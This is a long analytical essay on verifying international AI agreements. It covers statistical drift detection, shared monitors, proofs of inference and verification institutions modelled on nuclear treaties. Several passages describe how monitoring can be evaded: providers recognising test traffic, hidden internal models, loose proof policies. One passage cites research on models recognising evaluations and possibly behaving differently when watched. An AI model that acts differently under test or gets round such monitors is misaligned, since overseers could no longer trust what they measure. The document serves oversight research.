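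Suppose an update lowers the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question from 70 to 69 per cent. To detect this by counting answers, with 80 per cent power and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, A would need about 50,000 answers before the update and 50,000 after. If the service reports the log probability of "yes", A sees it fall from −0.357 to −0.371. If these readings normally vary by about 0.02, A needs only about 45 readings before the update and 45 after.

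Many services don't report probabilities, and B could falsify the ones it reports. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), from the same group, describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply. At a low temperature, a very small change in the model can then change which of the two usually appears. The paper reports a thirtyfold saving over existing methods, though suitable prompts were easy to find only for models that answer without first reasoning at length.

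Other tests are designed to identify the model that is answering. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. This would expose a crude swap, but a slightly retrained copy of B's model might still look like the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of check against providers who deliberately substitute models. Text-only checks were weak against subtle changes such as compression, while checks that used log probabilities worked better where these were available.

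The most sensitive comparisons use the model's internal values, as DiFR does. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these comparisons require the verifier to have the weights, the full text that the model read and the random seed. An ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these. A could use such methods only if B made them available, for instance in a guarded room like Cankaya's.

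### Sharing a test among five monitors

A two-sample test can tell A that replies have changed, but A may care about one behaviour in particular. A rise in refusals, for example, might reveal an undeclared filter. Suppose the model refused 5 per cent of A's test prompts in January, and A wants to notice if the rate reaches 8 per cent. A accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power. The number of prompts it needs in each period is about

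n = (2.58 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03²

The first bracket contains the normal distribution values for the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The second measures how much refusals vary by chance. The rise A is trying to detect is 0.03. The formula gives about 1,570, and a slightly more exact version gives 1,580.

Five monitors could share the work by each sending 316 prompts before and after. This would be cheaper for each monitor, and B would find five small customers harder to recognise than one large one. But all of a monitor's readings in one period depend on the same conditions, such as its account, the server that answers it and its grading program. An error in any of these can push all the readings up or down together.

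Suppose these period-specific errors give readings within one monitor a correlation of 0.01. That sounds negligible, but it means that a monitor's measured refusal rate in any period is typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, almost as much as the rise A is looking for. The formula used earlier for correlated judges gives the number of independent readings that would carry the same information:

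1,580 / (1 + 315 × 0.01) = 381

A would then detect the rise only 18 per cent of the time. Keeping the monitors' usual threshold, without adjusting for the correlation, would raise their false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent.

| How the monitors work | Effective number of prompts in each period | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| All readings err independently | 1,580 | 80% |
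| Each monitor tests on ten occasions per period, with a separate error each time | 1,210 | 66% |
| Each monitor tests on one occasion per period | 380 | 18% |
| One error affects all five monitors on one occasion per period | 94 | 4% |

Sending more prompts on the same occasion hardly helps, because one monitor's prompts are never equivalent to more than 100 independent readings, so five monitors can't exceed 500. Spreading the prompts over different days, accounts and locations works better. If all five monitors use the same faulty grading program, as in the last row, giving them separate graders would help more than adding a sixth monitor.

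A can estimate these errors. If every monitor also tests the frozen control model, the control's score should vary only by chance, and any larger change shows how much error the monitor's own methods introduce. Errors that come from B's service, such as a monitor being tied to one unusual server, don't appear in the control, so A has to look for them in the disagreements between monitors.

### The baseline and repeated tests

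A needs many fewer prompts if it uses the same ones before and after. Suppose 4 per cent of the prompts change from an answer to a refusal and 1 per cent change the other way. The net rise in refusals is still 3 points, but A needs only about 650 prompts because differences between prompts no longer add noise. But B may learn to recognise repeated prompts, so A could repeat some and use fresh prompts of the same type for the rest of the test.

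A can detect slow drift by comparing each week's results with January's. If it only compares each week with the one before, a rise of 0.1 percentage points a week will never stand out, though it adds up to more than 5 points in a year. For an open-weight model, A can keep a copy and generate reference answers at any time, but for a closed one it has to collect them through the public service at the time of the January test, because it can't collect more later. When B declares an update, the new version should pass the weapons test before A adopts it as a baseline. Otherwise, B could get an untested change accepted simply by declaring it.

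A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each week also adds up to a 41 per cent chance of at least one in a year. To hold the yearly chance to 1 per cent, A could set the weekly chance at 1/52 of a per cent, but would then need about 2,820 prompts a week instead of 1,580. Engineers who monitor factories often use a running total instead. Each week A would add the amount by which the refusal rate exceeded January's, less a small allowance for chance, and reset the total to zero whenever it fell below zero. An alarm would sound when the total passed a limit fixed in advance. A small, lasting rise in refusals would build up in the total even if no single week's result were convincing.

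### Proving which model answered

All these tests infer a change from the replies. A proof of inference instead ties each reply to a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced an open-source prototype called FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short enough for a customer to check:

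1. The provider publishes a commitment to the exact weights. This takes about 39 minutes for each model and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes.
2. After the model has replied, the provider works through the computation again and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that reply. To save time, it handles requests in batches.
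3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 to 21 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

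Proving a text still took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as reading it with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Proving is also slower with small batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second with 24 requests in a batch and 17 with one.

Doing that for every reply would probably take too much compute, but A needs only a random sample. One H100 could prove 3,200 replies, the number used earlier for re-runs, in a little over eight hours if each request fits into 1,024 tokens. As with re-runs, B would have to commit to its replies first so that it couldn't pick only those it can prove.

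#### Two programs that check the proof

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. FlashProve comes with two such programs. One is fast, written in C++, and meant for everyday use. The other is slow and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A proof in Lean shows that this second verifier accepts only statements that the system's security theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

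Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code all describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they match the paper's claims. A and C could each write their own checking program, since neither needs B's weights. That would protect them against a bug in one program, but not against a mistake in the protocol that both programs follow.

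#### The model that FlashProve proves

Like zkLLM, FlashProve proves the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers instead of the floating-point numbers that services normally use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, cites Anthropic's measurements of how often the two versions differ. The whole-number model's most likely token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another.

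Such differences add up over a reply. If 6.8 per cent of tokens differed independently, a ten-token reply would match completely about half the time, and a hundred-token reply less than once in a thousand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest B that served its model in the usual way would therefore fail a strict check.

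FlashProve also has a looser policy that accepts tokens the whole-number model ranks high enough, even if they aren't its first choice. Ordinary replies can then pass, but so might replies from a similar model, and the proof no longer establishes how B generated the text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either. By default, a proof covers a single token, so A must ask for one that covers the whole reply. Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed.

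B could close the gap by serving the whole-number model to its customers, though this might reduce quality somewhat. In Solberg's own system, which covers random sampling and the whole reply, the whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. But these proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models.

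Song takes the opposite approach and tries to prove ordinary floating-point serving without changing it. The design checks a random sample of operations and allows each a small rounding error. With the default settings, its guarantee applies only if operations making up at least half of the computation, or at least half of the reply's tokens, break the rules. Stricter limits require more samples and more computation. Song's main proof used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. The work is by a single researcher and only weeks old, so its security claims need outside scrutiny.

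#### What identity says about behaviour

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce this reply to this input. If the weapons laboratory tested a model with the same commitment in January, A can apply that test result to the model in service in June. This is considerably better than comparing samples, because even a tiny change to the weights gives a different commitment. Ticong adds that the customer must get the commitment from a trusted party, since B could otherwise supply one for the wrong model. The laboratory could publish the commitment in a log like those described earlier.

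A proof that the deployed model is the one tested in January doesn't show that the model is accurate or safe. If that test missed a dangerous ability, the model still has it. The model may also behave differently with a new system prompt or with tools that the laboratory never tried. A would therefore want commitments to the system prompt, tools and filters as well as the weights. Like a matching re-run, the proof can't rule out undeclared work on other machines.

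B may have its own reasons to cooperate. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers want to detect insiders who tamper with a deployed model. It also suggests confidential computing, which is faster than a proof but again requires A to trust the chip maker.

### What all outside testers miss

If A, C and three private laboratories all test B's public service, they share some blind spots. For example, none of them can reach a model that B uses only internally. B could keep its approved model unchanged for customers while its own engineers work with a far more capable one. Testing by a hundred more customers would provide no evidence about the internal model, but network taps on the internal cluster could show that it was answering requests, and employees would know about it.

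Second, B may recognise test traffic and treat it differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A could do something similar by sampling real traffic after B has committed to that traffic. B can't treat the sampled requests differently, because A chooses them only after the model has answered. Cankaya's gateway and guarded room would support this kind of check.

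Third, a model may behave differently when it seems to be under test, even if B is honest. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but testers can't assume that it will behave the same. Samples of real use help here too, although they reveal harmful behaviour only after it has appeared. A proof of inference would not help, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour.

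### What monitors can detect now

| Kind of drift | From outside, today | With the operator's cooperation | Not yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | A swap for a clearly different model, and small updates where the service reports honest probabilities | Samples that don't match the declared weights when A re-runs them, for the models that replay exactly | Any change to a closed frontier model, through proofs of its normal floating-point service |
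| Changed serving | Heavy compression or a new filter that affects many requests | The cause, from B's settings, system prompts and logs | Rare changes that reach only a few customers |
| Changed behaviour in use | Effects that monitors can reproduce with the same tools | Shifts in what users ask and how the model responds | Harmful behaviour that a model shows only when it does not expect a test |
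| Changed use of computing | Large new sites, and hints from a cheaper model behind the service | Large discrepancies in power use, traffic and declared work | Small covert jobs among declared ones |

Redundant monitors help most with detecting changed serving, because it affects ordinary customers, anyone can test for it, and monitors with separate accounts are less likely to be tied to the same server. They also help detect a swapped model. For the other two kinds, adding monitors who are customers of the same service helps little, because the evidence is in logs and data centres that only B can access.

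Cooperation is also most useful if it starts early. If B commits to its weights, settings and traffic records on the day of the January test, A can check them later using methods that don't work today, including better proofs. If B starts in June, A can compare June's model with later ones but has no reliable record of what B served between January and June.

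## Proposals that spread verification over several bodies

If B commits to its records in January, somebody has to keep the commitments, ask for the records in June, decide whether any mismatch is a violation, and respond if it is. One organisation could do all of this, or several could divide the work.

| Form | Who collects the evidence | Who sees it | Who judges | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
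| Mutual inspection | A's inspectors in B, and B's in A | The state that sent the inspectors | Each state | Each state |
| Shared data, national judgement | One network with stations in many states | Every member | Each state | States, alone or together |
| Overlapping inspectorates | Two or more inspectorates at the same sites | Each inspectorate | Each inspectorate | The governments that receive the findings |
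| Competing private auditors | Firms that the company hires | The firm and its client | The firm | Regulators, courts or customers |
| Company disclosure with outside checks | The company | The public, with more detail for an auditor | The auditor and the public | Regulators, courts or customers |
| One central inspectorate | The agency | The agency | The agency | Its member states |

Two bodies may check different things. Under mutual inspection, state A checks state B and B checks A, so each has only one monitor. When states share data, many governments judge B, but they may all rely on one set of readings. Only overlapping inspectorates always collect the evidence twice, which doubles the cost of collecting it.

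### Shared data in the test-ban network

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) groups the nuclear precedents into nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the best example of states sharing data but judging it separately. It provides for 321 stations around the world that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Host states own and run the stations, and a centre in Vienna sends the raw readings and its own analysis to every member. The centre can report where an event happened and how it differed from a typical earthquake, but under the treaty each state decides whether the event was a nuclear test.

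The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. If the data leave doubt, a member may request an on-site inspection. The treaty gives its 51-member Executive Council 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must approve. Under the earlier quorum rule, a state that wanted to block the inspection would need 22 members to vote against it or abstain. No state has used this procedure, because the treaty is still not in force. The United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

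Host states can also switch their stations off. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for a while. Stations in other countries kept working and would have detected a large underground explosion.

AI has no equivalent of this. An explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but a training run leaves little trace beyond the site's power supply and cooling equipment. Every tap and precise meter on B's computing has to be inside B's territory, so if B switches off a station, no station in a neighbouring country can replace it. The data are also more sensitive than seismic readings. A and B could still copy the division of labour. For example, if the evaluation room in Cankaya's design sent its verdicts to every member, a state with no AI experts would see the same findings as A, and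 each state could decide what they meant.

### Two inspectorates in Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina both developed uranium enrichment during decades of rivalry, and for years neither let outsiders inspect all its nuclear work. In 1991 they founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's facilities. That same year, the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose own inspectors check the same facilities. Each agency has to reach its own conclusions, but they coordinate their visits and share some equipment to save money. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement between them.

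This comes close to the last row of the table in the first section, where A and C each read every channel with their own staff. The shared equipment is a weak point, because a faulty instrument could mislead both agencies. Independent conclusions also didn't prevent a dispute over secrets. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, and the IAEA wanted a better view. They agreed to show inspectors more of the surrounding pipework but keep the centrifuges covered.

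Inspectors could accept that because uranium doesn't disappear. They can measure what enters and leaves the plant, and anything missing must be somewhere. Computing leaves no comparable material to measure later, so a second AI inspectorate that arrives in June can't measure the chip-hours B used on 3 March. It depends on records that somebody finalised in March. The second inspectorate would add most if it had its own tap in place from the start.

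The United States and China are also in a different political position from Brazil and Argentina. Brazil and Argentina had begun to show each other their nuclear sites in the late 1980s, before they created ABACC, their joint inspection agency, and the IAEA was already an established outside inspector. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, and there is no comparable agency to supplement their own inspectors.

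### The IAEA and the central alternative

The IAEA combines more of the work in one organisation. It sets its own detection goals, such as noticing within about a month if a state diverts 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. Its staff carry out inspections, and its 35-member Board of Governors votes on whether a state has broken its obligations. The board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council.

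That last step would fail if A and B were the United States and China, since each could veto any response against itself. A veto can also end the monitoring. In 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of a UN panel that had tracked violations of sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Eleven states later set up their own monitoring team, which kept some reporting going but lacks the UN's authority.

*Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, proposes a central AI inspectorate called the ISIA. It would continuously verify how chips are used at every declared cluster, and its Technical Secretariat would choose and update the methods. These could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-runs of declared work at one of the agency's facilities. The ISIA would be the only monitor, although it would draw on several sources of evidence. The plan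 would also require B to send its code and weights to a building run by somebody else. Cankaya puts the evaluation room inside B's data centre because of this concern.

### Proposals for rival states

Most other proposals for states try to avoid such an agency. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation between the United States and China to explore what the two could verify together, then examine how to turn broad goals into claims concrete enough to check. "No dangerous training", for example, is too vague for an inspector and would have to be narrowed to something like "no run above 10^26 FLOP at these six sites in March". The three approaches in their scheme would share few parts if people provided the oversight, cryptography the proofs, and taps or chips the infrastructure. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, but it does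 not settle on an institution and leaves practical arrangements to further research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, gives a more optimistic timeline. It finds that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, using simple monitoring hardware in the data centres and one data centre that both sides have verified. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee three kinds of audit, covering models, information security and company governance. These audits complement each other but don't overlap, so an information security audit won't find a dangerous ability that the model audit misses.

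#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes furthest in describing who would do what. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would proceed like this:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with auditors from both countries in the factories.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The plan's authors expect to find 98.5 per cent.
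3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites and confirm that the monitoring equipment is working.

The plan allows for the possibility that either side might use the missing 1.5 per cent to cheat. According to the plan's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

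Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. They report that it has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the others could verify what they were doing. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at a few billion dollars, which might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a system in which most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. American chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. A country that caught the other cheating could withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres without relying on a court or council.

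This solves the problem of one party blocking a verdict, because neither needs the other's permission to act. But Forethought doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the expected result under the plan is that both sides would lose their data centres, chip factories and much of their robotics industry. China might prefer to join the race. The design also works badly with a third power. If Europe's data centres were divided between places that the United States could reach and places that China could reach, the United States could no longer stop Europe without China's help.

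Most alarms will have innocent explanations, which adds to the problem. A state would probably hesitate to wreck both economies over an ambiguous one.

Current policy is moving away from the plan's first step. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which includes joint work against theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China was not among them and that a Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The partners may learn a lot about where chips go, but China would have no reason to accept their count.

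### Disclosure and private audits

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with the company's own records. They are two of the six authors of Plan A listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, but this proposal could begin in one country. It would show whether a company had moved computing away from work that makes its models more capable:

1. The company logs every job with the chip type, the chip-hours, the time, the person or account responsible, the model and the data. For an AI agent that starts further jobs, the log links them.
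2. It converts all chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work, other research, serving customers, misuse monitoring and idle time. AI programs and people share the sorting.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing.
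4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The third step uses the same arithmetic as random re-runs. If projects that use a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing are really capabilities work, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they use a fiftieth, the chance falls to 45 per cent. The sample helps only if readers can recognise a misleading description, and Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities work and other research is hard to draw.

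They also argue that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then. In their examples, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. If the error is 6 percentage points, a company that reports 20 per cent might be using 26. An outsider could still tell that the company had slowed down, but not whether it had kept exactly to the limit.

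The same error would matter more under a treaty that limits single training runs. Six per cent of B's 50,000 chips is 3,000 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. For an operator with a million chips, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips, which could reach the same total in 48 days. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to showing how a company divides its resources than to ruling out a forbidden run.

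Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal risk. Companies could begin by including them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial disclosures, where a false statement can bring heavier penalties. Directors might then check the figures more carefully themselves. But if the company picks and pays the auditor, it has the same influence over the auditor that factories had in Gujarat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Giving outsiders a copy of the evidence early would partly address this. Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the developer need not be the only one to hold tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

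#### Several risk assessors

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal for several organisations to examine the same company. The government would name private risk assessors and give each the same access to the company as an employee. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, for example at 1 per cent a month.

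An average gives each assessor more influence than a vote would. Suppose five assessors have equal weight and four put the risk at 1.2 per cent. If the company persuades the fifth to report zero, the average falls to 0.96 per cent and the company passes. The median, or middle estimate, would still be 1.2 per cent, and the company would have to persuade three of the five to pass. The assessors would also share some errors if they all used the company's own tests.

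The proposal concedes that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A computing limit that applies equally to every company gives officials less opportunity to single one out for punishment.

### What exists in December 2026

The main American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

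CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Each company therefore chooses and hires its own auditor, and the internal team that looks at the same controls also works for the company. Having a second outside firm repeat some of the auditor's work was one of the changes in the Gujarat trial, but the accord doesn't provide for it.

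The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is narrower than checking whether the company has told the truth about its computing, and it doesn't cover whether the deployed model is the one the auditor saw. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. If the board had its own access and staff, it could add a check that the companies don't pay for.

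Two California bills from 2025 would have given the state a role in overseeing private AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer some protection in court if its model later caused harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill depends on a single inspector, but if developers can choose their certifier, a lenient one may attract more of them, and a state official would have to notice the leniency and withdraw approval.

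Even less exists between governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had not yet issued a parallel statement. In September the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet working and that contact still ran mostly through senior officials. The two sides also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems.

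A warning channel can work without an inspector, but each government must know what is happening in its own companies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that the accord neither requires them to inform regulators nor sets reporting deadlines. If B's government learns of an incident only when a company chooses to mention it, A can't tell whether B's government concealed an incident or never heard about it.

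### Assurance and secrecy

Any stronger arrangement would require more access, and the history of nuclear test bans shows how asking for it can go wrong. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

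Daley stresses in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, although other disagreements remained. A simple example shows why science couldn't settle the numbers. Suppose the instruments leave some events ambiguous each year, one of them is a real test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

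| Ambiguous events in a year | Chance of catching the test with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 40 | 8% | 18% |

If a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter, three inspections are enough in the first row. In the second row three are too few but seven are enough, and in the third even seven are too few. Better seismometers would reduce the number of ambiguous events, but the 25 per cent threshold depends on how much the other side values the test and fears exposure. Opponents of a ban could always base their case on the third row. According to Daley, opponents in the real debate pointed out that a large underground cavity can muffle an explosion, and assumed the conditions that made this easiest.

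Daley argues that AI verification could produce a loop when A monitors B. B fears espionage and limits what A may see. This makes A less certain that B is complying, and critics in A use the doubt to demand more access, which increases B's fear of espionage. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help. If A received hourly figures on B's chip use, it could find covert work more easily, but it could also learn how often B starts new experiments and how often B's machines fail. B also has to consider what A's future AI systems might infer from data that A stores today.

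Data centres are especially prone to this problem. Like missile silos, they are large and visible, but the same building can hold military work, commercial products and permitted research. Daley compares this to biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing each channel so that it shows whether the inspected side is complying without revealing its secrets, and so that the inspected side can confirm what the other collected and kept. Cankaya's gateway and room are attempts at this. Nobody has shown that filterability works against a state, and it can't limit what A's intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Daley also suggests that experts test possible ways of cheating under assumptions both sides agreed on in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. Critics who still objected would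 have to say which tested assumption was wrong.

Using several bodies can make the loop worse. If each body that holds B's records has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 6 per cent with three bodies and almost 10 per cent with five. But B can accept more judges without accepting more copies of its secrets if they all work in one guarded room like Cankaya's.

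### Responsibility, power and speed

When three bodies could each catch a violation, each may assume that another is looking for it. Under the White House Accord, for instance, an internal team might leave a difficult question to the outside auditor, who leaves it to the board. The agreement with ABACC and the IAEA addresses this problem by making each agency responsible for its own conclusion about the same facilities. If a violation emerges later, both have to explain why they missed it.

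China's domestic oversight shows a different difficulty with dividing the work. Delo describes responsibility spread over the cyberspace administration, the ministries for industry and science, the planning commission and other agencies. Some of these lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models. This kind of division leaves no single body with both the authority to inspect models and the expertise to interpret the results. The American centre for AI testing has expertise but, according to Delo, an annual budget of only 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for Britain's institute. If one competent agency's budget were split among three, the three together might find less than the one would have.

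Verification could also give governments or a few companies too much power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support faster development of verification tools for parties that distrust each other, but want to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse to concentrate power. Agreements that cover more than chips increase this risk. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose an agreement that restricts dangerous research as well as large training runs, and checking what researchers work on is much closer to surveillance than reading a power meter is.

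Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A by arguing that its rules would affect chip factories, their large customers and data centres, not people with laptops. It compares them to the American rules for controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The comparison answers the fear of mass surveillance well. It is weaker on power between states, because no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy, while either the United States or China could halt the chips under Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* describes other countries as observers without a real vote, so dividing authority between the two states protects each from the other but does little for everyone else. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, which would remove some of the models that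 outsiders can now test on their own machines.

A central body could also be faster, because it doesn't need to wait for several verdicts. Daley warns that if a system finds a forbidden run only after the model has been copied, it provides information but no warning. Speed matters even more in Plan A, which allows computing to grow about a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought estimates that if the agreement then collapsed, rapid AI self-improvement that would otherwise have taken a year might take about two weeks. A council with four days to decide, like the one in the test-ban treaty, would use more than a quarter of that time.

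Collecting evidence and responding to it can follow different rules. Any single party could order quick, reversible steps, such as an extra inspection or a short pause at one site. More serious measures could require most parties to agree, since they would do the most harm after a false alarm. Daley's graduated consequences, which range from closer inspection to a suspension of market access, would fit this scheme.

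### Where a single authority returns

Several bodies can collect the same evidence and judge it separately, but they have to share some decisions, and a common standard is the hardest of these to avoid. If A counts a run as 10^26 FLOP and C counts the same run as 8 × 10^25 because it converts chip-hours differently, they can reach opposite verdicts even if both are honest. *Article VII* has the secretariat set the standard, and the White House Accord leaves it to the companies. In Forethought's description, even Plan A, which has no global regulator, has a joint consortium that decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. The standard also needs regular updates, because better training methods can produce the same ability with less computing and, as Daley notes, models can gain new abilities from longer reasoning without a new training run. Whoever updates the threshold can loosen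 or tighten the whole agreement without changing the monitors.

Somebody must also decide who counts as a monitor. The state does this in both California bills, and the government would choose the assessors and their weights in the scheme for US companies. ABACC partly avoids the problem because its inspectors come from both countries. In Cankaya's room, no party has to certify another's computers. This works for a few states but not for a market with dozens of audit firms, where somebody has to keep out unqualified or corrupt ones.

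A referee like the one in *Verde* needs very little authority to settle a dispute about arithmetic, but no similar test can determine whether a project improves capabilities. The test-ban treaty has no central verdict and lets each state reach its own, so states may disagree for years. In Daley's scheme, both sides govern a technical secretariat, but he acknowledges that no cryptographic protocol can determine whom the parties trust to judge ambiguous evidence.

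The proposals differ most on who can order a response. Plan A lets either superpower act alone, which prevents the accused state from blocking its own punishment but also lets a mistaken or dishonest accuser do enormous damage. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve. If A accuses B, and two of A, B and C must approve, B can't veto a finding by itself and A can't act without C. This protects both A and B only if C is independent of them and willing to offend a superpower when the evidence is good. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. C would then have to decide only whether the breach happened, not how to punish B.
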